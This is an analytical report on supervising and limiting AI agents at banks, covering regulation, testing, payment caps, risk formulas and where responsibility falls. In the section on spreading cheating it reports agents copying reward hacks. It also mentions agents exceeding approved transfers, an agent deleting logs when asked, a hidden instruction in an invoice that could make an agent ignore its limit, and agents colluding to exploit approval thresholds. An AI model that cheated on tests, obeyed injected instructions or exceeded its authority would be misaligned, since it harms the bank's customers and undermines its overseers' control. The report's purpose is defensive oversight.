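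Article 14 also covers few of the actions that banks are delegating to agents. In finance, it mainly covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk or set prices for their life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category. Loans to companies, payments, securities trading and the closing of money-laundering alerts also fall outside Article 14. It covers a bank's recruitment software only because the Act's list includes hiring in every industry.

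These requirements were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Until then, even a European bank whose agent rejects consumer loans has no binding duty under Article 14. However, EU data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention after certain fully automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

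The first risk of agents that FINRA lists, according to its announcement of the report, is that they may act "without human validation and approval." The second is that an agent may exceed the authority its user gave it or meant to give it. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do, but it doesn't demand approval of every action.

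Singapore's IMDA gives more definite advice. Its framework recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to audit whether their human oversight is still effective. These audits are the most useful recommendation, because without them a bank can keep counting approvals without learning how many errors they prevent.

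The FSB has moved away from relying on human review. Its June 2026 draft defined agentic AI as autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that the limits of human review at scale led the draft to point banks towards using AI to monitor AI. This helps only if the monitoring system doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it monitors.

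Members of the UK's AI Consortium have similar doubts about relying on human oversight. In February 2026, some expected human-in-the-loop oversight to come under growing strain as agents move from back offices to markets. One thought errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. In June, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, even though this may not be practical everywhere.

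### Testing and monitoring

If people can't check every action, banks have to rely more on tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. The OCC lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing vary with how material the use is. It suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent's error rate could fall from 1% to 0.5%, for example, but the bank would still be much worse off if one of the remaining errors sent a $5 million payment to a fraudster.

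Banks may also reassess an agent after a material change, including one made by a vendor. For more consequential agents, the OCC suggests testing whether the bank can detect a failure, suspend the agent and continue the work without it. The suggestion also covers other people's agents that reach the bank through its website or other channels. A bank that has tested its own payment agent may still not know how its systems would respond if thousands of customers' agents tried to move money on the same morning.

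FINRA concentrates on records. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report suggests that firms using generative AI log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and check regularly for errors and bias. These records are a sensible minimum, but they leave out an agent's tool calls and the data it received.

Trading is the main area where testing is already a legal duty. Ren and colleagues explain that RTS 6, the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to test their algorithms before use, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. An agent that sends orders by itself would probably come under these rules. If so, it would face stricter testing requirements in Europe than an agent that pays suppliers, even if the payments agent handled more money.

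Banks in the UK and Canada are supposed to validate models independently and monitor them for as long as they use them. Canada's Guideline E-23 sets expectations for each stage of a model's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. The guideline, which has applied only to deposit-taking institutions, will also cover insurers. A Canadian validator can cite it when a business unit wants to skip validation, though it doesn't solve the problem of how to validate an agent.

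The AI Consortium has suggested wargaming, among other methods. In wargaming, a firm simulates a crisis or feeds a system unexpected data to see how it responds. A bank might give its agents a false report that a large client has collapsed, and see whether they all freeze the client's payments at once. Members proposed this as an alternative to a human in the loop where having one isn't practical. It can reveal problems that someone reviewing single cases would miss, but only in situations that somebody at the bank has imagined.

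Another workshop proposed four steps for systems whose output no longer matches expectations. The firm identifies the type of failure, finds the signals that reveal it, determines the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls prepared in advance. For example, an agent that investigates alerts might stop looking up recipients. The signal would be a sudden fall in queries to the company register, the evidence would be the log of tool calls, and the control would be to send new alerts to staff. Most of this work happens before a failure, which suits a process where people have little time to react.

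No single bank can test how its agents interact with those of other banks. A third workshop argued that supervisors should consider whether the wider system can observe, test and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use agents safely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, concluded in April 2026 that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed such a risk. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank is also developing simulations with foreign authorities to find out when trading agents might all buy or sell at once.

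### Senior responsibility

Supervisors agree above all that a bank remains responsible for the result, however it divides the work between people and agents. The first four of the FSB's 12 practices cover governance of the whole organisation, and they highlight the role of the board and senior management (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, welcomed the practices in its response to the draft (GFMA, 2026), which suggests that banks don't find them very demanding.

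The OCC's framework is more specific. The board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and decide who can approve an agent at each important stage of its life. They may also receive reports on incidents, exceptions to controls, compensation paid to customers and dependence on particular suppliers. A board may set a separate risk appetite for SI, meaning how much risk it will accept, but the framework does not require one.

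Under SS1/23, a bank's board should approve its approach to model risk, and the bank should give one senior manager overall responsibility for it. Regulators can hold that manager personally accountable. MAS would likewise hold the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. In trading, the EU's markets authority, ESMA, holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others, according to Ren and colleagues, so a firm can't blame a vendor for an agent's trades.

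A responsible executive at the top doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching a given agent. A good test, proposed in the American Banker opinion piece that criticised the new US guidance, is whether a bank can immediately name a person, and not only a committee or department, who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Many banks probably couldn't. A person responsible for 500 agents would be accountable in name only, so banks should also limit how many agents one person owns and give the owner the power to switch them off.

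### Approving actions or answering for results

A bank can have both overall accountability and a human in the loop, and most supervisors want some of each, though some Bank of England and FSB executives put accountability first. The two conflict when a bank has to choose between spending money on reviewers and spending it on something else, and when a supervisor has to decide whether to require reviewers.

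The best argument for requiring approval is that it can prevent harm. Holding a bank accountable afterwards doesn't bring back a payment that a fraudster has already spent, or undo the eviction of a family whose mortgage application an agent wrongly rejected. An approval rule also protects people whose losses cost the bank nothing, and it is easy to state and enforce because an examiner can see whether an agent has permission to act alone.

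Suppose an agent freezes 200 accounts a day on suspicion of fraud, and ten of those freezes are wrong. Each wrong freeze costs the customer $500 in missed bills and lost time, but only one in ten of these customers gets compensation. If reviewers who cost $60 an hour spend six minutes on each freeze and catch 60% of the errors, the review costs $1,200 a day. It prevents $3,000 in customer losses but saves the bank only $300 in compensation. A bank that has to cover only the compensation it pays will rationally skip the review, even though the review prevents losses greater than its cost.

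The best argument for accountability is that approval often catches too few errors to justify its cost, and that a bank is better placed than its supervisor to find a control that is worth the money. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, and wrongly pays 1% of them. The bank loses $4,000 a day. Reviewing each refund for one minute would cost $10,000 a day, so even perfect reviewers would cost more than the errors. The bank would do better to spend part of that money on tests, or on a rule that limits refunds per customer.

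An approval rule can also weaken responsibility. If an employee has to approve 2,000 alerts a day, the bank can blame that employee for an error that almost nobody would have caught, while the managers who designed the process escape criticism. A bank that has to answer for the result has more reason to check whether the process works. Holding the bank accountable for results also remains useful for longer than requiring human approval, since human corrections may do more harm than good as agents improve.

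A supervisor can hold a bank accountable only for results the supervisor can see. Wrong refunds show up in the accounts, and clients complain about missing payments, but wrongly closed money-laundering alerts and biased loan decisions are much harder to see. In such cases, accountability for outcomes means little unless the bank re-investigates a random sample of cases and reports what it finds. A member of the AI Consortium suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents so that firms could learn from one another's failures. Such reporting would also help supervisors.

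Supervisors should therefore insist on human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, rare enough for careful review, and harmful mainly to people outside the bank. Rejecting a mortgage application or closing a customer's account would qualify. For small, frequent and reversible actions, accountability works better, as long as the bank measures the errors and compensates everyone affected, including people who don't complain. Freezing accounts falls in between, because a bank can lift a freeze within hours but has to act before the money leaves. The bank could let the agent freeze the account at once and require a person to confirm the freeze the same day.

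Where a bank does rely on approval, examiners could ask for its catch rate. None of the supervisors' texts sets a minimum, and any single figure would be arbitrary. But the answer would show whether the bank has measured the rate at all, and a bank that hasn't doesn't know whether its reviewers are an effective control.

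## Limits on an agent's authority

A bank that can't count on tests or reviewers to catch every error can still limit the damage an agent does. An authority limit restricts what an agent may do, to what value, how often and in which systems. Something other than the agent enforces it, so it works even if nobody understands why the agent made a particular choice. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, distinguish an agent's capability (what it can do) from its authority (what the bank currently lets it do).

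An agent that pays a bank's suppliers might read each invoice, match it to a purchase order and send an instruction to the payment system. Each payment has to pass several controls, none of which catches every problem.

### Before the agent starts work

The bank first writes down what the agent is for and what it must not do. For example, the agent may pay invoices that match an approved order, but it may not change a supplier's bank details or pay in advance. The written purpose gives staff grounds to refuse if another department wants to use the agent for an untested task, such as customer refunds.

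But a written prohibition is reliable only if the bank also removes the agent's permission to do what it prohibits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand helped write, describes an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install one and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

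The agent then needs an entry in the bank's inventory, with a named owner who can switch it off. An inventory helps a bank avoid Knight Capital's situation, in which a forgotten function could still trade. But it lists only the agents that people report. Staff can build agents without telling anyone, and some agents create others to handle part of a task. The bank can mostly solve this problem by giving login credentials only to agents in the inventory, so that others can't reach the payment system.

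Each agent should also log in under its own identity. If ten agents share a password, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, and a thief who steals the password can act as all ten. An agent should have access only to what its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The supplier agent, for example, needs to read orders and submit payments, but not to edit the list of suppliers.

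In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. Least privilege would have protected the contracts but would not have prevented false payments, because the agent needs payment access to do its job.

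The bank should also check permissions at every request. If it suspends a supplier at 10:00, an authorisation the agent obtained at 9:00 shouldn't still work at 11:00.

### When the agent tries to pay

The payment system can reject any payment above £5,000 and any payment beyond the agent's first 100 in half an hour. These limits hold even if a fraudster has complete control of the agent. Instructing the agent not to pay more than £5,000 is much weaker, because an invoice may contain a hidden instruction to ignore the limit.

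An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large one, for example by paying £5,000 four times instead of £20,000 once. The bank therefore also needs limits on the total paid per supplier and per day. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, of the consultancy Deloitte, warn that several agents could jointly learn to exploit approval thresholds while each step still appears to follow policy, though they cite no case of this.

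Limits also miss small errors. If the agent handles £320,000 a day and overpays by 1%, the bank loses £3,200 a day, or £800,000 over 250 working days, even if no payment comes near a limit. Aldridge and Krawciw similarly point out that the rules trading firms build into their systems restrict what a system may do, but don't reveal when its behaviour has drifted from what the firm validated.

The bank can require a second approval, from a person or a separate system, for irreversible steps. The first payment to a new foreign account is a good candidate. The approval should cover one exact amount and one recipient, and the payment system should block any payment that doesn't match. In Rupawalla's tests, agents sometimes moved more money than a manager had approved, and this check would have blocked those payments. A second approval protects against a single mistaken or hijacked agent, but not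 against errors that the approver also misses.

### While the agent is running

Live monitoring can reveal patterns that no single payment shows, such as a sudden rise in new recipients. Another warning sign, according to de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, is an agent that keeps approaching its limits without breaking them. They also propose comparing agents' mix of decisions with the mix the bank expected.

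In their simulation, this comparison gave a warning a median of 65 time steps before prohibited actions became frequent enough to count as a violation. A monitor that only counted prohibited actions gave 12 steps' warning. But the researchers designed the simulation so that the mix of permitted actions changed first, and the method may work less well when violations develop differently. It would also miss an agent that paid the wrong suppliers the usual amounts at the usual rate.

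If monitoring reveals a problem, the bank has to be able to halt the agent. The halt should cut off the agent's access to the payment system and cancel any queued payments, because a malfunctioning agent may not follow an instruction to stop. The Santander researchers suggest milder steps before a full shutdown, such as closer monitoring, reduced authority or a move to an isolated environment.

Stopping the agent can't recover money it has already sent, and it leaves invoices unpaid, so the bank needs a fallback. If the agent pays 800 invoices a day and the remaining staff can pay only 100, managers will want to restart it before anyone has found the fault. A simple program that pays regular bills from known suppliers could cover much of the difference.

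### After a change

The bank approved a particular combination of AI model, tools and data, so it should approve the agent again after a material change to any of them. Han argues that such changes should trigger reviews, rather than a fixed schedule. If a bank reviews its agents every January, a vendor's update in February can go unexamined for eleven months. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, also treat a new version of an AI model as a reason to validate the agent again. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. They point out that a single update can change how often an agent causes harm, how much of the harm the bank can reverse and how far it spreads.

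The bank can review only the changes it knows about. To detect unannounced ones, it can run the same test cases every morning and investigate any difference in the answers.

New approvals also take a lot of time. If 500 agents share an AI model and each needs eight hours of review after an update, the bank faces 4,000 hours of work. It can rerun standard tests for most of them and save full reviews for agents that can do serious damage. Reducing an agent's authority should also be easier than increasing it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would allow an immediate reduction after a violation but require evidence, human approval and a time limit for an increase.

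### A formula for one agent's risk

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money the bank loses if the borrower defaults (loss given default), times the amount the borrower owes at that point (exposure at default). With a 2% chance of default, a 60% loss and £10,000 outstanding, the expected loss is £120. For an agent, the formula becomes:

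EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = P(detect in time) × P(remedy, once detected)

Here is what the symbols mean, with invented values for a supplier agent working through a batch of invoices:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Probability that a single step is harmful | 0.1% |
| T | Number of steps before someone reviews the work | 20 |
| PHA | Probability of at least one harmful action | 1.98% |
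| Magnitude | Loss per affected payment if nobody repairs it | £400 |
| ψ | Share of the harm that the bank can reverse | 0.6 |
| SGH | Severity given harm: what the bank finally loses per affected payment | £160 |
| BR | Blast radius: how much the action can reach, here in payments | 100 |
| EH | Expected harm per batch | £317 |

The value of ψ is based on the assumption that staff detect 75% of harmful actions in time and can correct 80% of those. PHA corresponds to the probability of default, SGH to loss given default and BR to exposure at default.

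The formula helps a bank see what each control is for. Narrower permissions reduce h, and more frequent checks reduce T. Monitoring and delays before payment increase ψ, while value and rate limits reduce the blast radius. Doubling T to 40 raises PHA to 3.92%, slightly less than double. (Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as faster than linear, but their formula doesn't support that.)

Multiplying average values can badly understate the risk, because an attack makes all the factors worse at once. An attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from staff and looks for permissions that the agent rarely uses. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated tasks but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so they aren't estimates a bank should use, but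 multiplying averages probably does understate the risk in practice.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a bank can't make up for a lack of prevention with more detection. In their example, an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of tasks. Those tasks make up more than half of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least about $29,500, while the hypothetical firm tolerates only $2,500. Better detection and faster repair can't reverse these losses, so the firm has to make it impossible for the agent to take the actions that cause them.

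Nagaraj and Lee's proof assumes that review can't stop an action beforehand, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. An employee who has to release each payment can stop some of the bad ones. A £5,000 payment limit also acts beforehand, by capping how much the agent can lose in one payment.

### How much one agent can lose

Expected harm depends on h, which is hard to estimate when harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods. A bank can calculate a maximum loss without it:

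maximum loss = R × D × V × U

R is the number of payments the system allows per hour, D the time in hours from the first bad payment to the halt, V the limit per payment, and U the largest share of the money that the bank would fail to recover. For 200 payments an hour, 30 minutes to halt, a £5,000 limit and 40% unrecoverable:

200 × 0.5 × £5,000 × 0.4 = £200,000

This holds only if the rate limit also applies over short periods. If the payment system counts payments by the hour, the agent could send all 200 in the first 30 minutes, and the maximum would be £400,000. The bank can prevent this by allowing no more than 100 payments in any half hour.

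Halving any of the four numbers halves the maximum, but some reductions cost much more than others. Suppose the agent normally pays 800 invoices averaging £400 each over an eight-hour day. In its busiest half hour, it pays 75 invoices worth £35,000 in total. Staff cost £40 an hour and need 15 minutes to check a payment.

| Change | New maximum loss | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate limit from 200 to 150 an hour | £150,000 | None in normal use |
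| Lower the payment limit to £2,500 and send the 40 larger invoices a day to a person | £100,000 | £400 a day |
| Have an employee watch all day, so that a halt takes 15 minutes | £100,000 | £320 a day |
| Hold payments to new recipients for a day, so that at most 20% is unrecoverable | £100,000 | Some suppliers wait longer |
| Cap the total at £50,000 in any half hour | £20,000 | None in normal use |

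The cap on the total is by far the least disruptive way to reduce the maximum. Without it, the maximum has to be calculated as if every payment were for £5,000, although the average is £400. The cap rules out that case and still leaves £15,000 of room above the busiest normal half hour.

A cap is also more dependable in an attack than a quick halt or a good recovery rate. If an attacker hides the problem for an hour and moves the money so that 80% cannot be recovered, the maximum loss rises from £200,000 to £800,000 without the cap, but is £80,000 with it. A separate daily cap would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the problem until the evening.

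### Three uses in three tiers

Nagaraj and Lee suggest ranking agents by how many steps they take between human checks, whether the bank can reverse their actions, and how much they can reach. The OCC's framework uses similar factors. Three agents built on the same AI model could therefore end up in different tiers:

| | Internal drafting | Closing alerts | Paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Low | Middle | High |
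| Can the bank undo a mistake? | Yes, until someone relies on the draft | It can reopen the alert, but money may have moved | Often not |
| What one fault can reach | Usually one document | Thousands of alerts | As much as the payment limits allow |
| Human role | The user checks the draft | A person monitors, and specialists re-investigate a sample | A person monitors, and someone approves new recipients and large amounts |

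A drafting agent needs no separate approver because the employee who asked for the draft will read it before using it. It belongs in the low tier only if it can't send anything outside the bank, because an agent that can read client files and send email could leak the files, even if its official job is to draft memos.

Having staff approve every alert closure takes a great deal of their time and still misses many errors. The bank can let the agent close routine alerts and keep the most serious kinds for people, but it also has to re-investigate a random sample of the agent's closures. If a faulty update makes the agent wrong in 10% of closures, a sample of 20 from the first day has an 88% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). If specialists recognise the error and trace it to the update, the bank can reopen every alert closed since the update.

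A person should approve any payment where a mistake would be large or hard to reverse. The rest can go out under the caps while someone monitors them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is reasonable advice for a bank that hasn't yet built the limits into its payment system. Once the bank has built and tested them, using an agent for small payments to known suppliers seems defensible.

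A bank shouldn't choose a tier by simply averaging the factors. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that low scores on other factors shouldn't offset access to payments or the power to take irreversible actions.

### Harm from agents that each follow the rules

All these limits apply to one agent at a time, but several agents can cause harm together without any of them breaking a limit. One agent may have permission to add suppliers to the bank's list, and another to pay any supplier on it. Each permission is sensible, but together the agents can pay anyone. Goss and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a reconciliation agent and a settlement agent keep triggering each other until they delay trades across the bank.

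Banks can look for forbidden combinations of permissions by recording which agents share tools and data or can call one another. Software can check all 1,225 pairs among fifty agents, but longer chains are harder to check.

Discrimination can arise in a similar way. The Santander researchers simulated 200 lending components assessing two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had short credit histories, so estimates for its members were less certain. Every component lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty, and all of them adjusted the size of this reduction in response to the same reports of portfolio losses.

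Suppose two loan applicants each have an estimated score of 70, and the pass mark is 64. The uncertainty is 4 points for the applicant with the longer history and 10 for the other. If the lender subtracts half the uncertainty, they score 68 and 65, and both pass. If it becomes more cautious and subtracts all of it, they score 66 and 60, and only the first applicant gets the loan.

All 200 components in the simulation passed their fairness checks throughout, because each gave the same decision to applicants with the same adjusted score. But the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the researchers added a monitor for the overall gap, which reduced some components' authority and corrected the overshoot, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. The monitor could see the exact gap, which a real bank usually can't. But a bank can estimate the gap, and checking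 components separately would not reveal one like this.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that can see each other's work may copy its faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could also see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

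Catching attempts to cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 attempts, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The choice of AI model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are not forecasts for a bank. The results suggest, however, that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team.

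At a bank, one agent might discover that splitting a payment avoids the need for approval and leave the method in a shared record that other agents read. A limit on the total that all agents combined can pay each supplier would still apply. The bank should also remove rejected work from shared records instead of only marking it as rejected.

Starting each case with a new agent probably helps as well. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen the cheat. Warnings from honest agents in the large networks also reduced the share of cheats after three more rounds, to 12% instead of 30%.

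### Many agents, one provider

If 50 agents each have a maximum loss of £200,000 and run on the same AI model, one fault in the model could affect them all and cost the bank up to £10 million. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, adding agents that failed independently spread the risk and reduced the buffer needed per agent against severe losses. When the agents shared a model, the buffer per agent levelled off at about five times the figure for independent agents. A bank therefore needs a cap on the total its agents can pay, as well as a cap for each agent.

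Using several AI models reduces the shared risk but may not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on different models can still fail together if they follow one another more closely under stress. A bank that relies on one model can at least make sure its fallback doesn't depend on the same provider.

Caps on agents at one bank can't prevent many banks from having the same problem at once. Han studied 24.4 million US mortgage applications to 4,487 lenders in the six largest reporting states. In every year from 2019 to 2023, two systems evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the applications that lenders assessed automatically. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automatically assessed applications to a single system. These were older underwriting systems, not agents, and Han doesn't report a joint failure. But the data show that automated assessment can be concentrated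 in two systems even when there are thousands of separate lenders.

Firms can also get into trouble together without sharing a supplier. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, one or more large investment funds that traded by mathematical rules had to sell their shares quickly. Prices moved against many similar funds that had no formal connection to them. If banks' trading agents learn from the same news and pursue similar goals, each may stay within its limits while they all sell at the same time. The Bank of England is developing simulations to study this danger.

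### Whether limits remove the benefit

Putting a person at every step of an agent's work could defeat the purpose, as Goss and colleagues argue, but most limits have little effect until the agent reaches them. If a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, the supplier agent saves 80 hours of work a day. Sending the 40 invoices above £2,500 to a person takes ten of those hours, so the bank still saves 70.

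A limit can also be too low to make sense. If 60% of the invoices are for more than £100, a £100 limit sends 480 a day to a person. Checking them takes 120 hours, more than the clerks needed to pay all 800. A bank that is only comfortable with a limit that low shouldn't use an agent for this job. It may do better to use a simple program or, as the Australian Signals Directorate suggests for repetitive work in general, to eliminate steps that add little.

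Banks can relax limits as they gain experience. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and access. But a good record under a low limit is only weak evidence that a higher one is safe, partly because fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that can pay only £500. The bank should therefore raise the limit in stages and keep the cap on total payments. If the supplier agent's limit rises from £5,000 to £10,000 per payment but the cap stays at £50,000 per half hour, the maximum loss is still £20,000 on the original assumptions.

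## Who answers when an agent acts wrongly

Limits reduce how much an agent can lose, but someone still has to bear the remaining losses and explain them. People often use "responsibility" for four separate things. Control belongs to whoever could have prevented the action. Accountability is the duty to explain it. Legal liability determines who pays, and blame is the judgment that someone behaved badly.

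Suppose a fraudster poses as a corporate client of a British bank, and the bank's agent prepares an £80,000 payment to the fraudster's account. An employee approves it, along with 300 others that day. The head of payment technology had postponed introducing a one-day hold on all payments to new recipients because clients wanted faster service.

| | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who could have prevented the payment? | Mainly the head of payment technology |
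| Accountability | Who has to explain it to the regulator? | The executive in charge of payments |
| Legal liability | Who pays? | The bank, because the client never authorised the payment |
| Blame | Who do people think behaved badly? | The employee who approved it |

The employee had some control too, but reviewers miss many errors even when they have far fewer cases to check than this employee had. If the bank dismisses the employee and changes nothing else, the same fraud will work again the next day. The head of payment technology could stop it but has little reason to while others bear the consequences.

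### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control how it behaves. If the machine keeps learning from experience, neither may be able to do this. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

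Arguably, people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict the particular harm. The bank knows that its agent will get some payments wrong, even if it doesn't know which ones, and it chose how much money the agent could move. The law can also make the bank pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

That leaves only the possibility that nobody is to blame. A bank may test its agent carefully, set sensible limits and still lose £80,000 of a client's money to a new kind of fraud, perhaps without anyone having behaved badly. This is acceptable if the client gets the money back and someone is required to find out what happened. It becomes dangerous when the bank uses the lack of blame as an excuse not to repay the client or investigate.

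### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish was more worried about blame falling on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The employee who approved the £80,000 payment is in that position.

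Some overseers do deserve the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Both the driver and the company had some control and failed to use it, although charging only the driver made the case look like a crumple zone.

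A bank can test whether blaming a reviewer is fair by giving the same file, with the same time limit, to several competent colleagues who don't know about the error. If most of them also approve the payment, the process is at fault. If most telephone the client and discover the fraud, the reviewer should explain why they approved the payment.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the control that people need in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase came from debates about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

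- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An agent that closes every alert to clear its backlog fails the tracking condition, because the bank wanted the alerts investigated. A reviewer who approves 300 payments without understanding how the agent can fail doesn't meet the tracing condition, even though the bank has recorded who approved each payment.

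The conditions are hard to apply in a large bank because the person who understands how the agent fails, such as a validator, may not be the executive who has the authority to stop it. Tracking is also hard to verify, because an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

A bank can sometimes manage with less than meaningful control over an agent. For example, a £50,000 cap on payments limits the loss even if the agent doesn't respond to anyone's reasons. But a payment cap doesn't help a family whose mortgage application an agent rejects for a bad reason. Meaningful control therefore matters most for decisions where the bank can't easily limit the harm or repair it with money.

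### How finance assigns responsibility now

A firm keeps its legal duties whatever tool it uses. A US lender has to give an applicant the specific reasons for rejecting a loan, whether a loan officer or an agent made the decision. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

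The UK also holds individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank's most senior managers need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

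The regime makes a crumple zone less likely by putting accountability on someone senior enough to have control, but it doesn't rule one out. A bank could make an executive responsible for "AI" who has no say over the payment system, and that executive would then be in much the same position as the employee who approved the payment.

A contract can shift some of the cost to the vendor, but usually not much. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a bank pays £600,000 a year for an agent and a fault in it costs the bank £5 million, the bank recovers at most 12% of the loss under such a limit. The vendor may therefore carry little of the liability even if it has the most control over the AI model.

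### Reasonable steps over an agent nobody understands

No manager understands everything in their area, and the UK regime doesn't require them to. A case from before AI agents gives some idea of what it does require. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had relied on a supplier, SABIS, to run the platform, and the PRA found that Abarca hadn't done enough to make sure SABIS was ready.

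Abarca had too little evidence, and he could have asked for more without being able to follow SABIS's code. A manager responsible for an agent can also take reasonable steps without being able to explain its AI model. Suppose two managers launch the same agent. One has independent staff test it, caps its payments, re-investigates a sample of its work and rehearses shutting it down. The other relies on a letter from the vendor. If both agents make the same costly mistake, the first manager has a good defence, while the second has roughly the defence that failed for Abarca.

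If nobody at the bank can say what the agent is likely to do or how much it could lose, the manager has no basis for judging whether any set of controls is adequate. The reasonable step is to reduce the agent's authority until someone can answer those questions, or not to launch it.

The fact that every other bank uses similar agents does not necessarily excuse a manager. Common practice is relevant to what regulators can reasonably expect, but whole industries can be careless. In a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. If regulators judged managers only by what other banks do, the standard would fall as more banks deployed agents they didn't understand.

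### Banks shut out customers' agents

Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent belongs to a customer. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, and other AI companies have been adding tools for managing money. A customer can give such an agent a bank password and ask it to pay the bills.

Large US banks began to shut these agents out in mid-October. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, sets out three banks' positions, drawing on the *Financial Times*, a CNBC interview and JPMorgan's results call. Within about a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the big banks had drawn the same line: outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own. The details differ:

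| Firm | Position |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Keeps outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise |
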